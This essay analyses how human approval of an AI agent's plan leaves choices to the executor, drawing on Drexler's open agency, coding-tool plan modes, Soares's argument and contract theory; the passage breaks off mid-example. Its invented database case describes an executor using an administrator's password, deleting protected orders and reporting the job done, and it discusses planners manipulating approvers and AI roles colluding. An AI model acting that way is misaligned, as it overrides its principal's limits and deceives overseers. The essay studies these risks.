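# Approving an AI's plan: how much is still left to the system that carries it out

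## What does a person approve when they approve an AI's plan?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or placing orders. Plan approval is one way to keep an agent under human control. The agent first lists its proposed steps, and a person reads them and accepts, rejects or changes them before the work starts. Plan approval appears in proposals for using AI systems that nobody fully trusts, and software companies have built a modest version into the tools that programmers use every day.

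A *plan* is a finite written description of intended steps that people can read and approve before anyone acts on it. The *approver* is the person or body that accepts, rejects or amends the plan. The *executor* is the system or person that turns the approved plan into actions, and the *principal* is whoever the executor acts for. The approver and principal are often the same person, but not always. For example, an engineer may approve a plan that changes her employer's data. The planner and executor may well be the same model working under different instructions.

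### The open agency model

Eric Drexler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, based a safety proposal on this division. He argues that people discussing dangerous AI have mostly pictured a single powerful agent that has its own goals, plans in private and then acts on its plans, while people confront it from outside and hope it is benign. He calls this the unitary-agent frame. His alternative, the open agency, is an organisation with several roles, any of which an AI system might fill.

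In rough outline, people prompt several generative models with a goal, and the models produce many different plans, most of which are discarded. Other systems, designed to be independent of the planners and of each other, compare the plans and look for faults, which helps to select one. Agents then carry it out in increments, each with a bounded task, a schedule, a budget and some accountability mechanism. Further systems monitor the results, and their findings are used to revise the plan.

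Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a restatement from January 2025, divides the work into proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing. It explicitly leaves the choice to humans, with competing AI systems advising them on problems and options. His *Role Architectures* also leaves the choice to humans. Specialised agents carry out the work, competing to deliver reliable results on budget and on schedule, while overseers monitor spending, milestones and legal compliance and report to people.

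Drexler has large undertakings in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, where different people already plan, manage and audit the work. He grants that a single agent may be efficient and harmless for a narrow task that requires fast decisions, such as driving a car. But the pattern also works on a small scale. In his travel example, a system proposes itineraries, advises on the choice, and then makes the reservations, which is a bounded task.

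Drexler claims four benefits. The first is corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or change its goals without resisting. An agent may defend the goal it pursues against change, whereas a planning model receives its goal as a prompt, which people can rewrite to get a different plan. The second is interpretability, because the plan is a text people can read rather than something hidden inside an agent. The third concerns power seeking. Drexler argues that an open-ended goal can motivate secret plans to gain power, while a bounded task comes with limits on time and money. The fourth concerns alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. He thinks humanity might get only one chance to set the goals of a dominant agent, but people who direct an agency of many systems can keep adjusting them.

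Drexler argues all of this from structure and reports no experiment. In the original document he claims only that separated roles and small steps make imperfect alignment techniques work better and failures less catastrophic. The 2025 title makes a stronger claim. The points about corrigibility and interpretability concern the planner and its plan. The agents that do the work are constrained by budgets, schedules and monitoring, which limit how much an agent can spend and for how long, but don't settle what it does within those limits. The critic's reply that trust has merely moved to the executor is based on this gap.

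Drexler observes in a footnote that the components that carry out a plan must be able to interpret it as actions, and that humans may be able to interpret it too, "with caveats". In a later comment, he accepts that the models which develop and test proposals may exchange messages that no human can read. He thinks the plans themselves are different because they call for concrete actions by agents, which ensures "a basic form of interpretability". This seems right to the extent that a useful plan must be readable by at least the system that executes it. But the approver and the executor may still take the same words to mean different things. For example, "Delete the closed accounts" is clear to both of them until they meet an account that is closed in one sense and open in another.

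The executor may be as clever as the planner. Drexler notes that the open agency describes roles and relationships, and that large and arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of those roles. A capable executor is better at guessing what the approver meant, but it is also better at finding routes to the stated result that the approver never imagined.

Drexler also addresses the worry that AI systems in the different roles might collude against the people. He argues that collusion becomes hard when the systems are many and diverse, have opposed objectives, communicate through few channels, and make single decisions without a history. These conditions are realistic for planners and critics, and the passage is about systems that answer questions, with plans counted among the answers. The conditions suit an executor less well. Drexler lists a repeated decision process with observable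 actions among the conditions that help collusion, and this fairly describes an agent working through a plan. His argument therefore gives some reason to trust the plans offered to the approver, but less reason to trust the execution of the one chosen.

### Plan approval in present coding tools

A coding agent is an AI agent that reads and changes the files of a software project. By 2026 most of the well-known ones had a "plan mode", and these modes are very similar. In January, GitHub (2026) announced one for its Copilot command-line tool, in which the agent analyses the request, asks clarifying questions about scope and requirements, and builds a structured plan before it writes any code. With Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the user edits the plan through chat or directly in the file, then clicks to build. The agent in JetBrains' *Plan Mode* explores the project with read-only operations and writes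 a design document that records the scope, the key decisions and the reasons for them. xAI's *Plan Mode* is meant for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and the company advises users to skip it for renames and obvious bug fixes. Plan modes are also meant for work beyond code in the narrow sense. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* gives migrating a database as an example of something to plan first.

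These tools are much simpler than an open agency. Typically one agent writes one plan, with no rival proposals or panel of critics, and the same tool then executes it. Like Drexler's scheme, though, they have an approval step between the plan and the action.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user who approves a plan also chooses how later actions will be reviewed. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a page of the product's current documentation, the model in plan mode reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but does not edit the source code. Edits are blocked until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made a setting called "bypass permissions" available. The user can edit the plan in a text editor, and can then keep planning or approve the plan in one of two ways. With the first, the user reviews every edit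 individually. The second usually switches the session to "auto mode", in which a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the request. If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, the second option removes nearly all further prompts.

So clicking "yes" both accepts a text and sets what may be called the *delegation envelope*, the set of actions the executor may take without asking again. A person can approve the same text with an envelope that allows almost nothing or almost everything. Someone who reads the plan carefully but picks the second option out of habit has considered only the text, which is the smaller part of what they approved. Anthropic notes that auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This makes the model less likely to ask the person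 about something the plan leaves open.

There is some evidence that users read the plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. These are the company's own figures, from a post that argues for fewer permission requests, and a rejection may only mean that the user wanted a different design. Still, users who reject plans this often are probably looking at them, and we can't assume the same about the single-action requests, which they almost always approve.

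The user reviews ordinary prose. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) examined Claude Code's plan mode in December 2025 and found that a plan is in effect a Markdown file, plain text with light formatting, and has no structure beyond the text. Nothing in the file ties a later command to a particular step. The executor interprets the plan much as it interprets any other instruction. The text matters even more when the user chooses an optional setting that approves the plan and clears the planning conversation in the same click. The executor can then no longer see anything the user explained in that conversation unless it is also in the plan.

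The text also describes the project as it was when the planner examined it, so Salesforce warns users of its plan mode that the plan may need adjusting if they change the project between approval and execution. A person or the system carrying out the plan then has to notice the change and adjust the plan.

Developers know that plans have gaps. OpenAI's *Best practices* for its coding agent Codex recommends planning first when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. A public copy of OpenAI's *plan prompt*, the instructions given to the planning model, goes further and calls for a plan that is "decision complete", so that whoever implements it has no decisions left to make. A small example shows how far a sensible plan can fall short of that.

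### An invented example

The following case is invented. A company runs an online shop and keeps two databases. The production database is the live one, with real customers and real orders in it. The staging database is a separate copy on which programmers try out changes before customers see them. Over the years the programmers have created many test accounts in staging, and a developer asks a coding agent to clear out the old ones. The agent proposes a plan, the developer reads it, finds it reasonable and approves it. It reads in full:

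> Find closed test accounts in the staging database, back them up, delete them, run the tests, report.

Most people would approve this. It has a safe order, it names the right database, and it ends with a check and a report. Here is what it does not settle:

- What counts as closed. The database may have a status field that reads "closed", and it may also have a field for a closing date, and the two may disagree. An executor could also count an account as closed because nobody has logged in for a year.
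- Where the backup goes. It could be a new table in the same staging database, a file on the developer's laptop, or a shared folder that other departments can open. The first of these disappears if somebody resets staging next week.
- Which credentials to use. The developer may have given the agent a login with narrow rights, while a configuration file in the project contains an administrator's password.
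- What to do if something blocks a deletion. Databases commonly reject the deletion of an account while other records, such as orders, still refer to it. The executor could skip the account and mention it in the report, or stop and ask. It could also delete the orders first, or switch off the rule that protects them.
- What to do if the credentials also open the production database. The developer may not know that they do.

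A *compliant completion* is any full course of action that carries out the plan without violating any part of it. This plan has many. One executor uses the status field to decide which accounts are closed, saves the backup in a private folder, uses the narrow login, leaves the blocked accounts alone and lists them in its report. Another counts every idle account as closed, uses the administrator's password, deletes the orders that are in the way, and reports that the job is done and the tests pass. Both fit the sentence the developer approved, so in that sense she approved both, though she would be horrified by the second.

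The *residue* of the plan is the set of choices on which compliant completions differ. The executor's *discretion* is its power to make those choices. Discretion in this sense doesn't imply wisdom or good motives, since even an executor that picks the first option in alphabetical order exercises it.

A *deviation* is an action that breaks the plan. Deleting the accounts before backing them up would be one, and so would skipping the tests. Deleting accounts in production would be another, since the plan confines the work to staging, and the developer could point to the words that rule it out. She couldn't point to any that rule out logging in to staging with a password that also opens production. Some cases are less clear. Suppose the executor looks up a name in production, without changing anything, to check that a supposed test account doesn't belong to a real customer. The plan places the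 finding and the deleting in staging and doesn't mention looking elsewhere, so the lookup probably belongs to the residue, though that would surprise a developer who thought of production as off limits.

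## How does the argument that trust moves to the executor work?

The developer in the invented example approved a sensible plan, but an executor could follow it exactly and still produce a result she would never have allowed. Critics of plan-based safety made the general point well before coding tools had plan modes. The fullest early statement is a comment by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about alignment. He posted it on the forum LessWrong, under Raymond Arnold's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022).

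Arnold's post paraphrases a conversation he had with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. They imagine asking an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. An optimistic researcher might expect to stay safe by reading the plans and discarding the unfriendly ones, but Arnold doubts that people could tell which ones are unfriendly, and thinks they might have to read a great many before they found a good one. Wentworth says the danger is in the search itself, because most plans powerful enough to cure cancer involve gaining resources in ways that are bad for people, whether or not the system that finds them also acts on them.

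Soares is more concerned with what a plan has to contain than with which plans reach the approver. The world is large and chaotic, so a plan that fixed the response to every possible observation would have too many branches for anyone to write down. When an experiment surprises biologists, they often have to rethink the problem, and the author of a complete plan would have to do that rethinking beforehand for every possible result. An instruction such as "do some experiments and learn from the results" is short because it leaves this work to somebody else. In this sense, Soares says, reasoners are "a way of compressing plans". A reasoner here is any system, human or artificial, that takes in observations and works out what to do next.

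So an oracle with a hard enough task can return only four things, according to Soares:

- a report that it found no plan
- a report that it ran out of memory or time
- a plan that involves running a reasoner in real time
- a request for live observations, which it will answer each time with a single next action that people normally can't interpret

The two reports are useless. If the plan involves a reasoner, people need to align that reasoner. If the oracle hands out one action at a time, it is steering events itself, and the name "oracle" only makes people feel safer than they are. Either way, people need to align whatever chooses the actions.

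Soares also doubts that an oracle would supply a design for a clean, well-understood reasoner, since such minds are harder to design than messy ones. He thinks people would more likely let the plan call on some capable learning system they already had, and they might be unable to identify its goals or separate them from the rest of the system. This fits present practice fairly well, since when a user approves a plan in a coding tool, a language model that the user didn't design and can't inspect carries it out.

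### The steps of the argument

Without the oracle, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For the tasks in question, nobody can write a plan that settles every choice in advance.
2. Something must therefore settle the remaining choices while the work is going on.
3. That something is a reasoner, with tendencies of its own.
4. Whether the work turns out acceptably depends on how the reasoner settles those choices.

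It follows that people who approve the plan still have to trust the reasoner.

Whether anyone can write a complete plan depends heavily on the task. Richard Ngo, whose debates with Eliezer Yudkowsky had prompted Arnold's post, raised a related objection in a comment on it. He suggested replacing "cure cancer" throughout the post with other tasks, such as beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. The argument's structure stays the same, but it clearly fails for chess, and Ngo was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy. He wanted to know why curing cancer belongs with the dangerous tasks.

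One reply was that the danger depends on how hard the task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, whereas running a company is hard and involves customers and competitors. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the threshold should be at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold and offered only an intuition. Soares himself allowed that a cure for cancer might come from an enormous amount of fast trial and error, with no reasoner in the plan.

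Ngo was objecting to Wentworth's claim about searching for powerful plans, but his question also applies to Soares's starting point. Some tasks allow a nearly complete plan and others don't, and a task's difficulty is a poor guide to whether it does, at least in everyday work. Clearing test accounts out of a staging database is easy, but the plan for it still left a good deal undecided, because the accounts were linked to orders, logins and other things the plan didn't cover. A long proof may be much harder to find, yet leave nothing undecided once somebody has written it out.

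The least controversial step in the argument is that something must settle the choices the plan leaves open. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a model can produce a plan in a single response, but executing it takes further machinery that selects a step, performs it, observes the result and uses that result to choose the next step. The only alternative is for the work to stop as soon as it reaches an open choice.

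The claim that a reasoner must settle what the plan leaves open is easier to dispute, and commenters on Arnold's post disputed it by arguing about chess.

### How much can a chess book do for a beginner?

Soares used chess to illustrate this, writing that no oracle could tell you at the start of a game which moves to play, because even chess has too many possible continuations to list. One commenter doubted this, arguing that a good coach could probably write instructions in English for beating one particular weak player at least once. The commenter thought that a readable text might even give an amateur better than even odds of a single win against a named expert, by exploiting patterns in that expert's play.

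A casual player answered that chess depends on calculating ahead and judging positions, and that a beginner judging positions from a written procedure would need hours for every move. Another participant pointed out that some rules are compact, such as capturing towards the centre and not moving the pawns around the king. This participant doubted that a list of such rules written in one day would let a beginner beat a player rated 1200, a modest level, in a half-hour game, but was very unsure how good the best possible list could be.

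The hypothetical then became a match between Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, and a beginner with a chess book written by God. A sceptic was sure that Carlsen would win easily, because the beginner would need practice to apply even excellent principles and to decide what to do when two of them conflicted. The other side replied that God could predict Carlsen's moves and write the winning replies on half a page. The sceptic accepted this for a sealed and fully predictable setting, but expected Carlsen's real moves to depend on his mood and his previous games.

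Without perfect prediction, the book would have to steer Carlsen into lines where he has only one plausible reply at each turn. The sceptic tried to estimate how far that could go for a beginner who could memorise 1,000 moves from a 100-page book. If each move in a 40-move line is 98% certain, the whole line holds in only about 45% of games, because the probabilities multiply. In one real opening, past games suggested probabilities of 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85% for the first six replies. Together these give about a 20% chance of all six, so about four games in five would have left the book by then. The other side then gave up on forcing lines. The sceptic, after hearing of dramatic results in research on "machine teaching", had also stopped ruling out a large benefit from much better books.

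These figures are rough and come from a forum thread, but the effect of multiplying them is hard to avoid. A list of moves soon becomes useless when someone else also makes choices, even if each choice is fairly predictable. A book that teaches could do better, but it would do so by making the beginner a stronger player, who then decides what to play.

Soares conceded that one could plausibly compress a chess plan into something well short of a full reasoner, and that his comment had oversimplified. He had wanted to show that "my AI only generates plans" does not answer the alignment question. One still has to ask how the plan came to be so short, what kind of thinking it takes to carry it out, and why that thinking would lead to good outcomes. This version of the argument is better than the list of four outputs because it allows for executors anywhere between a rote list and a full mind.

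### Executors that do not reason

Some engineers build the executor as ordinary code. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) uses a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) as the planner and a fixed algorithm as the executor. The model picks strategies, orders reversible exploration, directs the robot to the viewpoints it needs and works out why an action didn't have the expected effect. Only the algorithm can dispatch an irreversible action. It also controls the sensing required beforehand and determines whether the robot has reached its goal. When the algorithm establishes that no safe schedule remains, the robot holds.

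People who use this design still have to trust the executor, but they can read and test it, and it has no aims of its own. They also still rely on the model, because the algorithm runs for a limited number of steps and then calls it again, much like Soares's oracle that asks for live observations. The designers divided the open choices by how serious a mistake would be, and the model gets the ones that the robot can undo. This works only if somebody knows in advance which actions are irreversible and what to check before each of them. That seems feasible for a robot with a short list of possible actions, but it is much harder for a coding agent with a command line, where one command can do almost anything.

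*Never the Number* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for systems whose answers people take as fact. A component that can make things up may influence which action the system proposes, but never which action it executes. The executor has no details to fill in, because the system must translate each intent the user confirms into exactly one effect and refuse unsupported requests instead of improvising something similar.

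The rule comes from a system that returned figures, and the paper extends it to actions by analogy. It suits work with a fixed data model and recurring kinds of question. The developer could use such a system to delete every account whose status field is "closed". She couldn't ask it to clear out the old test accounts, because deciding what counts as old is part of the job she wanted to hand over. So although something must settle the open choices, it doesn't have to be a reasoner when the work is narrow and well mapped, but it does for most of the work people give to general-purpose agents.

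### The argument in terms of two sets

Chess is an odd example because a chess book leaves its reader a vast number of choices without creating a safety risk. A beginner who makes those choices badly just loses a game. The danger from an executor therefore depends on whether any of the ways to settle the open choices are unacceptable, not on how many choices there are.

This can be made exact. Take a plan P and the situation in which the executor will carry it out. Let C(P) be the set of its compliant completions. Let A be the set of courses of action that the principal would accept if she could see them in full, including their consequences. Each member of either set is a complete course of action, from the first command to the final report. There are then three cases:

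- **C(P) lies inside A.** Every way of complying is acceptable. Approval is enough, provided that the executor complies, and it makes no difference how much discretion the executor has.
- **C(P) and A do not overlap.** The plan is bad. An executor that follows it does something unacceptable, and only one that refuses or deviates can avoid this.
- **C(P) and A overlap in part.** Some ways of complying are acceptable and others aren't, so the outcome depends on which one the executor picks.

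If someone removes the staging database after the plan is approved, the plan has no compliant completions. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the plan still formally counts as safe. But the executor has to stop or improvise, and the plan doesn't specify which. The lunar algorithm handles a similar situation by holding.

The developer's plan belongs to the case of partial overlap. Here are four of the choices it left open, with the answers she would accept:

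| Open choice | Ways to settle it | Ways she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as closed | status field; closing date; no login for a year | status field; closing date |
| Where the backup goes | staging database; her laptop; shared folder | her laptop |
| Which login to use | the agent's own; the administrator's | the agent's own |
| What to do about a blocked deletion | skip and report; stop and ask; delete the orders; switch off the rule | skip and report; stop and ask |

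If these choices are independent, there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 72 combinations, and she would accept 2 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 4 of them. These numbers are invented, like the case, and 4 in 72 is not the probability of a good outcome, since no executor picks at random. A careful executor might choose one of the four nearly every time, while one that aims only to finish the job might almost never do so. In its simplest form, the critic's argument is that the same plan and the same approval can lead to either result, depending on the executor.

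The executor can also fail by deviating from the plan. Let d be the probability that it deviates, h the probability that a deviation ends unacceptably, and q the probability that an executor that complies picks a completion outside A. The total risk is then (1 − d) × q + d × h. Suppose an executor deviates in 2% of runs, half of those end unacceptably, and it fills gaps unacceptably in 10% of the runs where it complies. The total risk is about 10.8%, and perfect obedience to the plan would only reduce it to 10%. Better plan adherence barely reduces the risk from an executor whose main fault is how it fills gaps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a related distinction when it calls for assessing a system's permission to act separately from the reliability of its actions. Here, approval grants the permission, and d, h and q describe the reliability.

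The approver can't see C(P) either. She reads the text, imagines a few ways it might go, and approves if those look fine. Another comment beneath *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* shows how little this check can cover. A chess oracle that can't write out a whole game might tell the player to open with the queen's pawn, look at the board, and then ask for another plan. Whoever approves this has approved one move and left the rest of the game to later answers. In the comment's next example, the oracle gives a plan more likely to win, which is to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went and then ask for another plan. The question looks like small talk to the approver, but the grandmaster realises from it that his opponent knows about an affair, and he loses on purpose.

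The Madrid plan is bad however anyone executes it, so it counts against approval rather than the executor. The worry that an unsafe planner might write its plans to manipulate the people who approve them also counts against approval, and it would hold even if the executor were perfect.

### Three claims of different strength

People who say that trust moves to the executor may mean that some trust remains with the executor, that most of it does, or that approval adds nothing. To compare these claims, let p₀ be the probability of an unacceptable outcome when the executor acts without showing anyone a plan, and p₁ the probability when someone must approve a plan first.

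**Some trust remains.** This claim is that p₁ is above zero because of what the executor might do. It requires only one plan, such as the database plan, with an unacceptable compliant completion, and an executor that might pick that completion. It holds even if the world is predictable, the task is easy and the executor can't reason, since a crude script can also pick the administrator's password. Even where every compliant completion is acceptable, people still have to trust the executor to comply. A defender of plan approval could hardly deny any of this. Drexler gives his executing agents budgets and monitors, which would be pointless if he thought the plan alone made them safe.

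The argument about C(P) and A does not establish that most of the trust remains after approval. A natural reading of that claim is that p₁ is more than half of p₀, so that approval removes less than half the risk. Whether this is true depends on empirical questions about how often real plans have unacceptable completions, how often executors pick them, and how many bad outcomes a person reading the plan would have prevented.

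Soares reaches a roughly similar strength of conclusion by adding two premises. The first is that the tasks that matter are so hard that most of the important thinking has to happen during execution. He has in mind "pivotal acts", feats large enough to end the danger from AI, and says he knows of none that looks easy enough to escape his list of four outputs. The second is that nobody will be able to check the goals of the available reasoner. Ngo's series of tasks is a good test of the first premise. The premise looks true of a year-long research programme, where the approved text may amount to "run experiments and follow up whatever works", but it is false of renaming a variable. Most commercial uses of agents fall somewhere between these, and the argument alone doesn't establish where.

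"Most" could also mean that most of the *remaining* risk comes from the executor, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. The second could be true even if approval had removed 99% of the original risk. The executor's share of the remaining risk grows as approvers get better at catching bad plans.

The claim that **approval adds nothing**, meaning that p₁ equals p₀, needs much stronger premises, none of which holds in general. The executor would have to ignore the plan, the approver would have to let through every dangerous plan unchanged, or the plans would have to exclude nothing that the executor might otherwise have done wrong. The database plan, for example, excludes deleting accounts in production and deleting them before the backup. If the developer adds "use only your own login", the number of combinations falls from 72 to 36, and all four acceptable ones remain.

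*Osprey* (2025), which presents a framework for using AI agents in safety-critical control systems, gives a practical reason to expect some benefit from approving plans. When an agent thinks and acts in short cycles, people have few natural points to step in before a costly or irreversible action. Osprey therefore generates the complete plan before the agent calls any tool, and in its planning mode users can approve, edit or reject individual steps. Rejecting a step changes what a compliant executor will do, however it fills the gaps in the other steps.

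Soares's comment supports the claim that approval adds nothing only for the oracle that gives out one uninterpretable action at a time, because nobody can usefully approve an action they don't understand. About a plan that involves a reasoner, he concludes only that the reasoner needs aligning, which could be true even if the plan has ruled out a good deal.

Approval could even make matters worse, so that p₁ is higher than p₀. In Claude Code, a user who likes a plan can approve it together with a wider delegation envelope. If she would otherwise have checked each edit, the plan's reassuring text has led her to let the executor make choices she would have reviewed.

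## What choices does a plan leave open, and why would anyone leave them open?

The developer could have readily settled some of the choices her plan left open if anyone had asked her, but she had never thought about others. How a choice can be settled also depends on what it concerns. The word "closed" only needs a definition, but using the administrator's login requires permission.

### What the open choices are about

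Most of the choices in the database example are of seven kinds:

| Kind of choice | Examples from the database plan |
|---|---|
| Means | which login to use; which program makes the backup and where it goes |
| Targets | whether to include test accounts that another team created |
| Quantities and timing | all at once or in batches; now or after working hours; how long to keep the backup |
| Meaning of the plan's words | what "closed" means; whether "delete" covers an account's saved addresses |
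| Responses to surprises | what to do about a blocked deletion or a failed test |
| Actions the plan never mentions | installing software; changing a configuration file; looking up a name in production |
| When to stop or ask | whether to carry on after finding 4,000 closed accounts where she expected 40 |

These kinds of choice overlap. For example, deciding what "closed" means mostly settles which accounts are targets, though an account can be closed in every sense and still belong to a colleague who needs it. Actions the plan never mentions are the hardest to foresee. A careful reader can check each phrase of the plan, asking which accounts, where and how many, but no phrase would make her think of the configuration file. The last kind, whether to stop and ask, affects all the others because an executor that asks gives the choice back to the developer.

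*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) sorts the gaps in a request, which it calls *closure gaps*, by what has not been specified precisely enough. A gap is semantic when it is about what someone is asking for, evidentiary when it is about the grounds on which the system may act, procedural when it is about the method, and institutional when it is about whose authority the system acts under. One of the paper's examples is the instruction "Notify the customer", which could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or requesting approval for it.

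In the database plan, the meaning of "closed" is a semantic gap, and so are most questions about targets. How to back up the data, how large to make the batches and how to respond to a blocked deletion are procedural questions. Using the administrator's password and running the lookup in production raise institutional questions, since the executor could do both but needs to know whether it may. The evidentiary gap is a useful addition because the table has no row for it. For example, the developer might have exported a list of closed accounts last month and left it in the project folder. The executor would have to decide whether to trust that list or the current records, even if everyone agreed on what "closed" means.

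Armesto and Kolb define the size of the gap in each of the four dimensions as one minus the probability that the specification is sufficient for a given class of actions. If there is a 70% chance that the plan defines "closed" well enough for deleting accounts, the semantic gap for deletion is 0.3. The gap for listing the accounts could be close to zero, even though the wording is the same. They treat risk as raising the standard for all four dimensions, so a formatting change can go ahead with gaps that would be unacceptable for a production release. A choice that makes no difference to anyone, such as the order in which the executor deletes the accounts, is part of the residue but hardly counts as a closure gap.

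Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so Armesto and Kolb suggest estimating them from signs such as how often the system asks for clarification or is denied permission. They call the work a conceptual framework and report no experiment. Their main hypothesis, still untested, is that closing the largest gap helps more than giving the model extra time to think, at least when the gaps are large. Both are executives at Taller Technologies, which develops two of the systems they cite as examples. The four gaps are best treated as a checklist, and they make a fairly good one.

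Their longest example also includes a choice left open on purpose. An assistant must rebook a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. Within these limits, which they also call a delegation envelope, it may hold a fare and draft a notification. Nobody has told it which flight to take, since that would defeat the purpose of delegating the job.

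### Why people plan only in part

Philosophers who study intention think plans normally leave some choices open. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as elements of partial plans. If you intend to fly to Boston on Friday, you can arrange other things around the flight before deciding how to get to the airport.

*Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a summary of Bratman's later essays, explains that people's plans are partial because their time and attention are limited. A partial plan raises problems of means, since someone who intends an end must at some point settle how to reach it. Their existing plans rule out any solutions inconsistent with them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of those essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, says that plans usually begin quite sketchy, and people have to fill them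 in with workable subsidiary plans when the time comes.

In the database plan, too, "back them up" leaves open where to put the backup. The next step, deleting the accounts, rules out storing it in the account records, because the deletion would destroy it. So a later step can narrow an earlier choice without mentioning it.

In Bratman's typical case, though, the person who makes the partial plan also fills it in, and her other plans help to filter the options. The developer may have promised a colleague that the staging database will stay usable until Thursday. If she cleared the accounts herself, that promise would lead her to wait. The executor has only the file and whatever it can find in the project, so the same partial plan excludes less when somebody else carries it out. Bratman's account explains why it is reasonable to leave gaps, but it doesn't show that it is safe to let another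 party fill them.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a stronger claim, that plans are "necessarily vague" because they have to accommodate circumstances nobody can foresee. She argued this while working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, in *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), the thesis behind her 1987 book of the same name. In her account, people use plans to think about what to do, but plans don't determine what they do. Researchers in cognitive science had treated a plan as a kind of program that controls a person's behaviour, and vagueness as a defect to repair by adding detail.

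Suchman compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will have it in front of her. The map is useful only if she can match it to what she sees, and she has to do that herself, whatever is printed on the map.

Suchman also retells an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had his students write a short conversation on the left side of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. Garfinkel kept asking for more accuracy and clarity. When he told them to assume that he would know only what they had literally written, they gave up and said the task was impossible. Suchman explains that every clarification added something new that needed clarifying. More time wouldn't have let the students finish, because they weren't copying out a list that already existed in the speakers' heads.

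This is good evidence that there is always more to explain to a reader who takes nothing for granted. It is weaker evidence about ordinary plans, because their readers take a lot for granted. Nobody has to tell a language model that a backup should be readable afterwards. It is more likely to lack local knowledge, such as which colleague still uses which account.

Suchman studied people trying to work a large photocopier with a computerised help system, and found that the system's insensitivity to particular circumstances was a fundamental limitation. A modern coding agent can adapt much better because it can inspect the database before and during the work. In doing so, the agent matches the plan's text to the situation, which Suchman says no plan can do. The agent's greater ability makes the plan more useful, but it also leaves the agent more to interpret.

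She also remarks that when people later describe what they did as following a plan, they tend to omit the improvised parts. An executor's report that it backed up the accounts, deleted them and ran the tests has the same weakness, because it repeats the plan's steps and would read the same whichever login the executor had used.

### Who decides what an agreement leaves out

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) compares a sales contract with an employment contract. In a sales contract, the parties agree now on a specific thing, such as painting a particular fence for a set price. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the tasks later, within a range the worker is willing to accept. An employment contract makes sense when the employer can't yet tell which task will be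 most valuable and the worker doesn't much mind which one it is. If the worker minds some tasks a great deal, it is rational to limit the employer's authority.

Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt describe Simon's trade-off as one between flexibility and the employer's moral hazard, the temptation to use power for one's own benefit when someone else suffers the consequences. The employer may pick a task that is slightly better for the business but much worse for the worker.

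Simon's employer leaves the task open in order to choose it later, with better information. When the developer leaves a choice open in an approved plan, however, the executor makes it. Waiting still helps, because the executor will know more about the database by then than anyone did when the plan was written. But the person with the authority no longer makes the late decision, so the risk of moral hazard moves from the one giving the orders to the one carrying them out.

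Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, ask who decides when a contract doesn't provide for something. They distinguish specific rights, which the contract assigns, from *residual rights of control*, the right to decide everything about an asset that the contract does not explicitly assign. Somebody must hold these residual rights, because a decision will eventually come up that no clause covers. Grossman and Hart assume the asset's owner holds them. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. If the book sells well and the contract doesn't provide for a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to have one.

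Applied to the database, this rule gives the right to decide to the company, which owns the accounts and the machines. But the executor has the login and is there when the question arises, so unless it stops, it exercises the company's control. Grossman and Hart come close to defining ownership as the power to exercise control, so in their account the owner normally has that power. An agent given broad credentials has it without being the owner.

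In their model, a missing clause also doesn't lead to a wasteful decision when the question comes up, because both parties can see the new situation and renegotiate at no cost. The second print run goes ahead if it is worth having. The printer can demand a better price for agreeing, though, and the prospect of this bargaining affects how much each side invests beforehand. An executor that stops to ask gives the developer a similar chance to renegotiate. If it doesn't stop, she may never learn that there was a decision to make, and the model no longer rules out a wasteful one.

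The parties to a contract can also agree on who will make a decision and leave the decision itself for later. *Satisficing Contracts*, by Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, models two parties for whom thinking takes time. In equilibrium, they may leave some future transactions unspecified and state only which of them will have the right to decide, so that party can put off the thinking. The developer could do the same by adding "ask me about any account you can't delete". What happens to those accounts would still be undecided, but she would make the choice instead of the executor.

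### When is it worth writing something down?

Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, explain gaps in contracts by the cost of writing them. A complete contract would have to describe both what the parties should do and in what circumstances, and an optimal contract may save on either description. Too little detail about behaviour leaves the parties *discretion*, while too little about circumstances causes *rigidity*, an obligation that stays the same when the situation calls for something else.

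As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the developer has to deal with the location of the backup, and each detail in the plan takes her one minute to write or check.

1. She can say nothing, which costs nothing. The executor then picks a bad location in 30% of cases.
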